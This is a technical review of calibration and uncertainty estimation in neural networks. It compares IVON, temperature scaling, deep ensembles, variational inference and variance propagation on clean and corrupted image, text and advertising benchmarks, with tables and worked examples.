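Their largest experiment trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. Every method made 200 passes through the 1.3 million training images, which took about 30 hours on eight GPUs. IVON used λ = N, a posterior temperature of 1.

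| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 | 0.349 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 | 0.326 |
| IVON, mean network | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 | 0.316 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 | 0.315 |

With 64 samples, IVON's ECE was a third of AdamW's. SGD is the fairer baseline, because Shen and colleagues left one of AdamW's settings at its default and say that a larger value might have brought AdamW closer to SGD. The mean network's ECE was 0.003 below SGD's, a small difference given SGD's standard deviation of 0.009 between runs. Averaging predictions over the samples therefore produced most of the improvement in calibration, while training with noisy weights produced most of the improvement in accuracy.

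Shen and colleagues also trained four networks on each of three smaller datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. The table gives the ECE for seven of the twelve combinations of network and dataset.

| Dataset and network | SGD | IVON, mean network | IVON, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
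| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, 110 layers | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.030 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| TinyImageNet, 110 layers | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-20 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.060 |

Counting ImageNet, averaging IVON samples gave a lower ECE than SGD in 12 of 13 cases. The mean network alone had a higher ECE than SGD in four cases. Unusually, nearly all of the improvement for the 110-layer network on TinyImageNet came from training rather than averaging.

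The one failure is ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, where averaging raised the ECE from 0.020 to 0.060. ResNet-20 is the smallest network and classified only about half the test images correctly. It was probably too small to overfit, so SGD left little overconfidence to correct. Averaging lowers confidence anyway, which would have made the predictions underconfident. The NLL hardly changed, from 2.014 for the mean network to 2.017 after averaging. Tuning might have helped, since Shen and colleagues chose IVON's settings for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and reused them for every other combination of network and dataset.

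Their results on text are less consistent. They trained a recurrent network with 2 million weights on three classification tasks. On news topics, the ECE was 0.055 with SGD, 0.017 with IVON's mean network and 0.014 after averaging. On film reviews, averaging lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.7% and raised the NLL from 0.428 to 0.568. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, IVON's ECE of 0.029 was half SGD's, but its accuracy was exactly 68.54% in every run. This suggests the network nearly always predicted the more common class, so its low ECE means little.

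Other groups have obtained smaller gains from averaging. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) proposes a new optimiser and compares it with IVON. Averaging lowered IVON's ECE from 0.018 to 0.013 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and from 0.092 to 0.071 on CIFAR-100. In the larger experiment, the new optimiser was more accurate, but IVON was better calibrated.

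*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) found no gain from averaging over sampled networks on 170 tabular datasets. Its networks take a table's labelled rows as input and classify new rows. For the smallest network, the NLL was 0.446 for the mean network, 0.456 for a single sample and 0.449 for an average of 64 samples. The mean network and the 64-sample average both had an accuracy of 80.7%. One possible reason is that such networks are pretrained on so many tables that little uncertainty about their weights remains.

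### Other Bayesian methods and deep ensembles

Shen and colleagues compared IVON with other Bayesian methods only with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, because Bayes by Backprop is hard to apply to larger problems. They ran each method five times. Monte Carlo dropout averaged 32 predictions, and the other Bayesian methods averaged 64. The deep ensemble consisted of five networks trained with SGD, and Multi-IVON averaged five independently trained IVON models.

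| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| VOGN | 92.4% | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Multi-IVON | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

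Bayes by Backprop had a higher ECE than SGD, although it minimises the same kind of objective as IVON and started from the same posterior. The benefit of variational training therefore depends heavily on the optimiser. Monte Carlo dropout matched IVON's ECE without a special optimiser, but IVON had better accuracy and NLL.

*Flat Posterior Does Matter For Bayesian Model Averaging* (Lim, Yeom and colleagues, 2024) also reports mixed results for Bayes by Backprop. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, it cut the ECE from SGD's 0.123 to 0.037 and the NLL from 1.976 to 1.874. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, it lowered the ECE from 0.050 to 0.027, but accuracy fell from 81.2% to 75.8% and the NLL rose from 0.569 to 0.715. Lim and colleagues blame posteriors that settle in sharp regions of the loss. They modified training to minimise the highest loss among distributions near the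 current one. For the residual network on CIFAR-10, this reduced the variational method's ECE from 0.067 to 0.028 and its NLL from 0.632 to 0.431.

The deep ensemble had a better NLL than IVON (0.198 against 0.219) and higher accuracy, but IVON had a lower ECE. The ensemble required five training runs and five forward passes per prediction, while IVON required one training run and 64 passes. Using fewer samples makes IVON's predictions faster but worse. Shen and colleagues found that the gains from averaging level off as samples are added, and that averaging improved GPT-2's predictions only with more than eight samples.

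An ensemble gains more accuracy than IVON because its members differ more. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), networks trained from different random starts reliably end up in different basins (regions of low loss surrounded by higher loss), whereas runs that share the early part of training and then see the data in different orders can end up in the same one. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that networks sampled around one solution often had quite different weights but made similar predictions, while networks from different random starts made predictions that differed much more. IVON samples from a single Gaussian, so its samples resemble those taken around one solution.

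### Why averaging IVON models raises the calibration error

Multi-IVON has the best accuracy and NLL in the comparison, but its ECE is more than three times that of a single IVON model. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, explain how this can happen. For two-class problems, they define a deviation from calibration,

$$\mathrm{DC}(p)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)^2-p(1-p)\bigr]$$

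where y is 1 if the first class is correct and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability given to that class. DC is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. They show that the DC of an equally weighted average of K classifiers is

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{DC}(p_i)-\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i-p_j)^2\bigr]$$

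The last term is positive whenever the classifiers differ, so averaging calibrated classifiers gives an underconfident result, and the effect grows as they disagree more.

For example, suppose that two classes are equally common and that two networks rely on different features, each of which points to the right class 80% of the time, independently of the other. Each network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8, so it is calibrated. The networks agree on 68% of inputs, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68), but the average of their probabilities for that class is still 0.8. On the other 32% the average is 0.5, which is correct. Averaging therefore raises the ECE from 0 to 0.68 × 0.14, or about 0.10.

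Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, show that an ensemble of calibrated members must be underconfident if it is more accurate than they are. Calibrated members are, on average, as confident as they are accurate, and averaging their predictions cannot raise confidence.

Multi-IVON is underconfident. A single IVON model was right 92.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.008, so its average confidence was at most about 93.5%. Averaging five such models cannot raise that confidence, yet Multi-IVON was right 94.4% of the time. SGD's networks had an ECE of 0.040 and were presumably overconfident, which is why averaging five of them lowered the ECE to 0.014. Multi-IVON's NLL still improved because the averaged predictions separate the classes better.

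Averaging predictions can also worsen calibration in methods other than ensembles. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on CIFAR-100 with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. Averaging then raised SWAG's ECE from 3.3% to 5.5% and Monte Carlo dropout's from 4.9% to 9.1%. They propose averaging the predictions first and then fitting one softmax temperature, which can be below 1, to the result. On small training sets, such as 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) confirms that two ways of fitting one shared temperature to a whole ensemble work about equally well.

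### Variance propagation

Shen and colleagues did not include temperature scaling as a baseline, although it takes much less computation than averaging 64 predictions. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that log-likelihoods are comparable only when each method uses its best softmax temperature, because otherwise a method can score higher just because its default temperature is better.

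Wieczorek and colleagues compared sampling from the posterior with using only the temperature-scaled mean network, so their results show what the learned variances add. The networks were trained with IVON and included the ImageNet networks of Shen and colleagues. Wieczorek and colleagues also tested variance propagation, which replaces sampling with a single pass that computes a mean and a variance for every activation.

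In a fully connected layer, the mean and variance of an output y, leaving out the bias, are

$$\mu_y=\sum_i \mu_{w_i}\mu_{x_i},\qquad s_y^2=\sum_i\bigl(\sigma_{w_i}^2\mu_{x_i}^2+\mu_{w_i}^2 s_{x_i}^2+\sigma_{w_i}^2 s_{x_i}^2\bigr)$$

Here each weight has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each input x has mean μ and variance s². If a weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its input is exactly 3, the output has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.09. If the input instead has a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.2, the output's variance rises to 0.142. The formula assumes that inputs and weights are independent. Variance propagation ignores correlations between activations because tracking them would take far too much memory.

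Activation functions need a different rule. An earlier method, Streamlining, approximates each function by a straight line at the mean. For a ReLU unit whose input has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 1, the line is flat, and Streamlining gives the output a mean and variance of zero. But the input is positive in 31% of sampled networks, so the output's true mean is 0.20 and its variance is 0.17. Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), the method of Wieczorek and colleagues, uses these exact values.

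Normalisation layers divide activations by their standard deviation across the layer. Streamlining computes this divisor from the means alone, whereas CVP also includes the average variance of the activations. CVP's means therefore drift from those of the mean network, while Streamlining's remain identical until the last layer. Both methods then draw logits from the resulting Gaussian and average their softmax probabilities, which takes almost no time.

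Because errors accumulate from layer to layer, CVP also multiplies the variances at several layers by factors that Wieczorek and colleagues fitted on validation data. Without these factors, the average ECE over their six benchmarks rose from 2.19% to 4.06%, so CVP's good calibration comes partly from the kind of fitting that temperature scaling does. CVP takes two to three times as long as one ordinary forward pass.

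### Temperature scaling against averaging

The table covers four of the six benchmarks and omits the two visual question answering tasks. Wieczorek and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Vision Transformer for CIFAR-100 and trained a small one from scratch for CIFAR-10. For NLVR2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true, they used BEiT-3, a pretrained network for images and text. Coverage is the largest share of inputs that a model can answer while keeping its error on those inputs at or below 0.5%.

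| Benchmark | Mean network | Temperature scaling | Four samples | Streamlining | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ECE | 3.48% | 1.34% | 1.60% | 1.43% | 1.40% |
| ImageNet, coverage | 7.1% | 10.2% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 4.64% | 2.80% | 1.99% | 3.01% | 1.91% |
| CIFAR-100, coverage | 39.2% | 37.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 6.92% | 1.11% | 1.21% | 1.06% | 0.91% |
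| CIFAR-10, coverage | 16.8% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.9% | 20.2% |
| NLVR2, ECE | 5.92% | 1.21% | 3.93% | 1.38% | 1.27% |
| NLVR2, coverage | 8.5% | 8.5% | 14.0% | 8.2% | 14.6% |

On ECE, temperature scaling beat four samples on three of the four benchmarks, with a quarter of the computation. It lost on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, the ECE was higher with more samples, at 1.18% with two, 1.60% with four, and 2.2% with the 64 that Shen and colleagues used. Adding samples lowers the average confidence and, in these experiments, also raised accuracy, so the averaged predictions probably became underconfident. Fitting a temperature after averaging, as Rahaman and Thiery recommend, might correct this, but Wieczorek and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the mean network.

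Except for the ImageNet one, these posteriors were also much colder than the Bayesian posterior, which has a temperature of 1. Wieczorek and colleagues chose IVON's settings for good selective prediction and set λ to 3.5 million for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, which gives a posterior temperature of about 0.014.

### Why one temperature hardly changes the ranking

Coverage depends only on how a model ranks its inputs by confidence. With two classes, as in NLVR2, a single temperature cannot change that ranking, so temperature scaling left coverage unchanged at 8.5% while cutting the ECE by four fifths.

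With more classes, the order of inputs by confidence can change with temperature, because confidence then depends on all the logits. Suppose a ten-class model gives one input a top logit 2 above its closest rival and 10 above the rest, and another input a top logit 4.5 above all nine others. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.88 and 0.91. At T = 2 they are 0.70 and 0.51, because raising the temperature moves more probability to the nine weak rivals of the second input than to the one strong rival of the first.

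Changes that improve calibration need not improve the ranking of inputs by confidence. On ImageNet, temperature scaling raised coverage from 7.1% to 10.2% at 0.5% error but lowered it from 23.7% to 23.5% at 1% error. On CIFAR-100, it lowered coverage at both error rates.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a classifier's ranking of its answers falls short of a perfect one, which would place every correct answer above every wrong one. BEiT-3 was right on 83.4% of NLVR2 questions, so with a perfect ranking it could answer about 84% of them at 0.5% error. No real model could achieve this if some questions are inherently ambiguous, but 84% is far above the 8.5% that BEiT-3 actually answered at that error rate.

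In experiments with three networks on CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left this shortfall nearly unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the shortfall the most. Averaging the networks' predictions can improve the ranking of inputs by confidence because it lowers confidence most where the networks disagree.

The evidence that IVON's samples improve the ranking in the same way is strongest on CIFAR-100, where four samples raised coverage from 39.2% to 44.9%, with standard errors of about 1 point. On NLVR2, the rise from 8.5% to 14.0% is less certain because both figures have standard errors of almost 3 points. At 1% error, coverage rose from 17.1% to 21.8%, with standard errors below 2 points, but at 5% error the mean network answered slightly more questions than the four samples did. On ImageNet, four samples did no better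 than temperature scaling, and on the small CIFAR-10 model they did no better than the mean network.

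## Results on corrupted images and other artificial shift

On unshifted data, temperature scaling gives calibration close to that of model averaging, because it fits the temperature to images like those in the test set. When the test images are blurred or noisy, the network makes more mistakes, but the temperature stays at the value that suited clean images.

### Why one temperature fails under shift

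Suppose a two-class network makes many predictions in which the chosen class's logit is 3 higher than the other's, which gives an unscaled confidence of 0.95. If 88% of these predictions are right on clean validation images, the best temperature for them is 1.5, because sigmoid(3/1.5) = 0.88. If the test images are then blurred until only 70% of the predictions with this margin are right, matching that accuracy requires a temperature of 3/ln(0.70/0.30) = 3.54. The scaled network still uses 1.5, so its confidence stays at 0.88, which is 18 points too high.

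Model averaging can adjust to the blur, but the logit's variance has to rise a lot. By the sigmoid formula, a mean logit of 3 gives a confidence of 0.88 at a variance of 3.2 and 0.70 at a variance of 29, so the blur would have to raise the variance about ninefold. Blur may also shrink the margins, which lowers the confidence of both kinds of model.

Zou and colleagues trace the problem in real networks to the loss that sets the temperature. The validation NLL averages over right predictions, whose loss is close to zero, and wrong ones, whose loss is large, so more wrong predictions in the validation set raise the best temperature. They tested this with a 152-layer residual network on ImageNet, which made 27 wrong predictions for every 100 right ones on the validation images. They picked images to build easier and harder validation sets and fitted a temperature to each. ECE on ordinary test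 images was low when the validation set had about the original ratio of wrong to right predictions, and rose as the ratio moved away from it.

Their remedy uses two temperatures, one fitted to the ordinary validation set and one to a hard set with ten wrong predictions for every right one. A new, unlabelled test set gets a mixture of the two. The weight on the ordinary temperature is the network's average confidence on the new data divided by its average confidence on the validation data. For example, temperatures of 1.5 and 10 multiply the logits by 0.667 and 0.1. If average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the weight is 0.75, the logits are multiplied by 0.525, and the effective temperature is 1.9. The method generally improved calibration on shifted data and did not worsen it on unshifted data. However, it depends on the network becoming less confident under shift, so a network that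 stays confident gets the smallest correction. If average confidence falls only to 0.76, the effective temperature is 1.57.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the comparison that most later work copies. They tested seven methods: an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, variational inference, and last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference. The ensembles had ten members. Variational inference used Flipout, and on photographs it averaged 128 sampled networks per prediction. Except on ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues tuned every method for the best log-likelihood on unshifted validation data, so the corrupted images did not influence the settings.

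The variational network stores fewer numbers per weight than the ensemble (two against ten) but uses more forward passes per prediction (128 against ten). Many of those passes may be unnecessary, because the Brier score of variational inference on blurred CIFAR-10 images improved little beyond five samples.

The first experiment tested a small LeNet on MNIST digits that were rotated or moved sideways. Variational inference learned a distribution over the weights in every layer. It had the lowest accuracy of all methods on ordinary test digits, but the best Brier score by a wide margin under strong shift. It was the least confident method overall, and its high-confidence predictions were the most accurate. On images of letters, it had the highest predictive entropy, while most other methods were confident. Temperature scaling had a worse Brier score under shift than every method except the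 ordinary network.

Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking on MNIST did not hold on any other dataset. A model that has low confidence on every input loses a little on easy digits and gains a lot on badly rotated ones, so part of the success on MNIST may come from this rather than from a response to the shift.

### Corrupted photographs

Ordinary ResNet-20 networks were hard to train with variational inference, so Ovadia and colleagues altered the network. They made one layer in each residual branch random and kept the other weights deterministic. They also removed batch normalisation, used SELU activations, let the data determine the width of the prior, and searched carefully for good starting values. Any difference in CIFAR-10 scores between the variational model and the other models therefore combines the effects of the random weights and the new design.

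They computed every score for each method on all 80 corrupted versions of the test set and reported the quartiles. The lower quartile roughly describes mild corruption and the upper quartile severe corruption.

| Method on corrupted CIFAR-10 | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier, lower quartile | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
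| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.670 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
| Variational, last layer | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.246 | 0.431 | 0.732 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.349 | 0.633 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 |

Under corruption, temperature scaling more than halved the ordinary network's median ECE. But its ECE grew eightfold from the lower to the upper quartile, as the example with the fixed temperature would suggest. Variational inference had a higher ECE than temperature scaling at all three quartiles. Its Brier score was worse than the ordinary network's under mild corruption, but better than temperature scaling's at the median and upper quartile. At the upper quartile, only the ensemble had a better Brier score than variational inference.

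A lower Brier score with a higher ECE suggests that variational inference improved refinement, which temperature scaling cannot change much. The improvement may come from the random weights or from removing batch normalisation, whose recorded averages come from clean images and do not match corrupted ones.

Median NLL ranks the methods in the same order as the Brier score: 1.120 for the ordinary network, 0.871 for temperature scaling, 0.823 for variational inference, 0.771 for dropout and 0.653 for the ensemble. The labels of the other NLL quartiles in the CIFAR-10 table appear to be swapped, because the values marked as the 25th percentile are larger than those marked as the 75th.

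Ovadia and colleagues found full variational inference difficult to get working on ImageNet, so they ran only the last-layer version there.

| Method on corrupted ImageNet | Median ECE | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.102 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.726 |
| Variational, last layer | 0.106 | 0.766 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.667 |

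The last-layer version was no better than the ordinary network on either dataset, which feature collapse would explain. Dropout had less than half the ordinary network's ECE on ImageNet but a worse Brier score, so one score is not enough to judge a method.

Seven years later, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a different network, ResNet-18, and ensembles of four networks. Its results for single networks, dropout and ensembles closely match the originals on clean images and at the strongest corruption. It did not include variational inference, so the original variational results lack this confirmation.

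### Text and advertising data

For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a recurrent network on ten newsgroup topics and tested it on posts about ten other topics. Only the ensemble's predictions consistently had higher entropy on the new topics. The last-layer variational model made more confident mistakes than the ordinary network, and temperature scaling raised predictive entropy on the new posts very little.

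The advertising task was to predict whether a user would click on an ad. The data came from the company Criteo and had 37 million examples, about a quarter of which were clicks. To create shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical feature with a random value at a chosen rate. This imitates categories that appear and disappear over time.

Variational inference failed here. Its Brier score was 0.512 at every quartile, its NLL 7.479 and its ECE 0.254, however much of the data was randomised. A model that always predicts "no click" with near certainty would produce such numbers. If 25.6% of the examples are clicks, its Brier score is 2 × 0.256 = 0.512 and its ECE is about 0.256. The NLL then corresponds to a predicted probability of about e^−29 for each actual click. Always predicting the average click rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.38.

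The median Brier score was 0.385 for the ordinary network, 0.391 for temperature scaling, 0.373 for dropout and 0.366 for the ensemble. At the median, the first two were no better than a model that ignores its input. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097 for the ordinary network. A temperature below 1, fitted before the shift, could have this effect because it raises confidence.

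### Training against confident mistakes

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, used variational inference on ImageNet and added a term to its objective that acts on calibration directly. They sort the predictions in each minibatch into four groups, according to whether a prediction is right and whether its predictive entropy is above a threshold. The model should be certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong, so their measure is the share of predictions in those two groups:

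$$\text{AvU}=\frac{n_{\text{right, certain}}+n_{\text{wrong, uncertain}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

Counts jump from one whole number to the next and have no useful gradient, so the training loss replaces each count with a sum of smooth terms. These depend on the confidence p and the predictive entropy u of each prediction. The loss is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{n_{\text{right, uncertain}}+n_{\text{wrong, certain}}}{n_{\text{right, certain}}+n_{\text{wrong, uncertain}}}\right)$$

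The table shows the terms for four two-class predictions, with a threshold of 0.5 nats.

| Prediction | Entropy u | Group | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.95 | 0.199 | right, certain | p(1 − tanh u) | 0.764 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.60 | 0.673 | wrong, uncertain | (1 − p) tanh u | 0.235 |
| Right, confidence 0.65 | 0.647 | right, uncertain | p tanh u | 0.370 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.90 | 0.325 | wrong, certain | (1 − p)(1 − tanh u) | 0.069 |

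The loss is log(1 + 0.439/0.999) = 0.36. Krishnan and Tickoo add three times this loss to F(q). They train with F(q) alone for the first few epochs, then set the entropy threshold halfway between the averages for correct and incorrect predictions.

If the model's confidence in the mistake in the last row rises to 0.99, the smooth term for that mistake shrinks from 0.069 to 0.009 and the added loss falls to 0.32. Taken alone, the added loss would therefore encourage the worst kind of error in this example. The cross-entropy part of F(q) counteracts this, since it rises from 2.3 to 4.6 nats for the same mistake. The experiments show that the combination is useful, but the explanation may be less direct than the formula for AvU suggests.

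To make variational inference work on ImageNet, Krishnan and Tickoo started from a trained 50-layer network. They centred the prior on its weights, set each starting standard deviation to half the size of the weight, and trained for 50 more passes through the data. For the ordinary network, temperature scaling and the ensemble, they used Ovadia and colleagues' published predictions. The following medians are for the strongest of the five corruption levels.

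| Method on ImageNet, strongest corruption | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.174 | 5.12 | 0.987 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.139 | 4.99 | 0.970 |
| Variational inference | 0.114 | 4.85 | 0.943 |
| Variational with added loss | 0.045 | 4.82 | 0.935 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.090 | 4.62 | 0.922 |

Full variational inference did better than temperature scaling here on every score, a result that the 2019 benchmark could not provide. With the added loss, its ECE was half the ensemble's, but the ensemble kept the better NLL and Brier score. Krishnan and Tickoo describe their model's calibration as the best available under shift, which holds for ECE but not for the proper scoring rules on ImageNet. All these models are close to useless at this strength. For comparison, a model that gives each of the 1,000 classes the same probability has a Brier score of 0.999.

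On CIFAR-10, the results allow a rough separation of the two ingredients. These are average ECEs over the 16 distortions at the strongest level:

| Network | Without added loss | With added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.5% | 23.2% |
| Variational | 23.9% | 13.7% |

Each ingredient lowered the error by about 8 points on its own, and together they lowered it by 18. The ensemble averaged 16.1%. Plain temperature scaling of the ordinary network reached 19.9%, better than either ingredient alone. The comparison is slightly different by median, with 0.111 for the variational model with the added loss and 0.105 for the ensemble.

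Krishnan and Tickoo also measured the probability that a strongly blurred image gets a higher predictive entropy than a clean one. On ImageNet this was 93.4% for the ordinary network, 95.5% for the ensemble, 96.4% for variational inference and 97.6% for variational inference with the added loss. On CIFAR-10 variational inference reached 85.9% without the added loss and 95.5% with it, against 92.4% for the ordinary network. So a variational model's entropy is not necessarily better at separating blurred images from clean ones, even where the model is better calibrated.

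### IVON on corrupted images

IVON took no longer than SGD to train on ImageNet. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) still says that variational training on ImageNet takes too much computation, which may be true of older algorithms, and uses a smaller dataset instead. The evidence on IVON is much thinner for corrupted images than for clean ones, because the only corrupted dataset Shen and colleagues tested it on was CIFAR-10, with the same ResNet-20 networks that they had compared on clean images.

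IVON was the best method at low levels of corruption. At high levels SWAG was clearly better, and IVON was about level with the other Bayesian methods but still ahead of standard SGD training. Shen and colleagues do not explain SWAG's advantage. Their version of SWAG keeps some of the correlations between weights and ends training with 40 passes at a constant learning rate, and either difference could matter. The experiment did not include temperature scaling as a baseline for these networks, so it does not show whether IVON's averaging works better on corrupted images than fitting a single temperature.

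They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images from outside their classes. The score below is the probability that the model is more certain about a familiar image than an unfamiliar one.

| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| SWAG | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| VOGN | 89.3% | 89.0% |
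| IVON | 89.2% | 89.0% |

IVON improved on SGD by 2 to 3 points, and SWAG and VOGN matched IVON to within the variation between runs. Shen and colleagues point to a different advantage, in predictive entropy. IVON's entropy stays concentrated near zero on familiar images, as SGD's does, and spreads out on unfamiliar ones, whereas the other Bayesian methods' predictions are less certain on familiar images too.

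Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, compared ordinary deep ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks across several datasets, architectures and approximation methods. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones did better on unshifted data. The Bayesian ones did better on out-of-distribution measures, so the choice between them depends on how much shift the user expects.

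### How the network's shape changes the result

Most of these comparisons use one architecture per dataset, and the ranking of methods can depend on that choice. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared mean-field variational inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small fully connected networks of varying width and depth. They used regression on an artificial curve with one input, so their results bear on classifiers only indirectly. To create a shift, they trained on the middle of the curve and tested on the two ends.

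With 200 ReLU units in one hidden layer, neither method became noticeably more uncertain outside the training range. As the networks got wider, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo became very overconfident there, and its intervals contained almost none of the true values. Variational inference with ReLU units then gave the best results overall, although its average predictions were less accurate. With sigmoid units, variational inference did badly and returned to the prior in the widest networks, as the theorem by Coker and colleagues predicts.

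Sheinkman and Wade suspect that their sampler failed to explore all the peaks of the posterior, which would make its predictions too certain, so their result does not show that variational inference is closer to the truth than the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues sampled more thoroughly, and their networks were less robust to corrupted photographs than ordinary networks, for reasons related to the posterior itself.

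### Ensembles against one larger network

The ensemble of ten had the best Brier score on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it also had ten times as many weights as the other methods. To test whether size alone explained its results, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks on CIFAR-10. This did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and strong corruption. They concluded that the ensemble's good calibration did not come simply from its larger capacity.

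Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, disagree. They first examined the usual explanation, which is that the members of an ensemble disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction by 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, and the uncertainty of an ensemble then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{U(\bar p)}_{\text{ensemble}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}U(p_i)}_{\text{average member}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}_i\bigl[p_{i,k}\bigr]}_{\text{disagreement}},\qquad U(p)=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^2$$

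If an ensemble's two networks give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. Their disagreement, the variance of the probabilities summed over both classes, is 0.18. The ensemble predicts 0.6, and its uncertainty of 0.48 is the sum of the average uncertainty and the disagreement. The disagreement also equals the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score improves on the networks' average score. If the class is correct, the networks score 0.02 and 0.98, an average of 0.50, and the ensemble scores 0.32.

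Abe and colleagues confirmed that ensemble members disagree more on shifted data. Each member also tends to be more uncertain there, and when the researchers compared clean and shifted images on which the average member was equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same. For 13 ensembles on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the differences were at most a few percentage points or were not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore carries little information about shift that a single network's probabilities do not already contain. It still lowers the ensemble's confidence, so the finding is consistent with the low ECE of ensembles in the benchmarks.

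They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of the same depth. The two had nearly the same Brier score on CIFAR-10, and they improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Both results held on the original test set and on a second one that other researchers had collected in the same way.

Finally, they looked at how performance on shifted data depends on performance on unshifted data, using over 200 single networks. Ensembles followed the same relationship as single networks for accuracy, NLL, Brier score and calibration error. This suggests that an ensemble is more robust because it is a better classifier on clean data, and that a single network that is equally good on clean data would be equally robust.

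The two results can both be right, because the experiments compared ensembles with different kinds of single network. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters, which gives about four times as many weights, and compared the doubled network with an ensemble of ten. Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that already matched the ensemble on clean data. If the doubled network fell short of the ensemble on clean images, the relationship between clean and shifted performance predicts that it would also fall short on corrupted ones. But Abe and colleagues based their main analysis on newly collected test sets and left most of the work on corrupted images to an appendix. The case for a single large network is therefore least developed for heavy noise and blur, where ensembles had their clearest lead in 2019.

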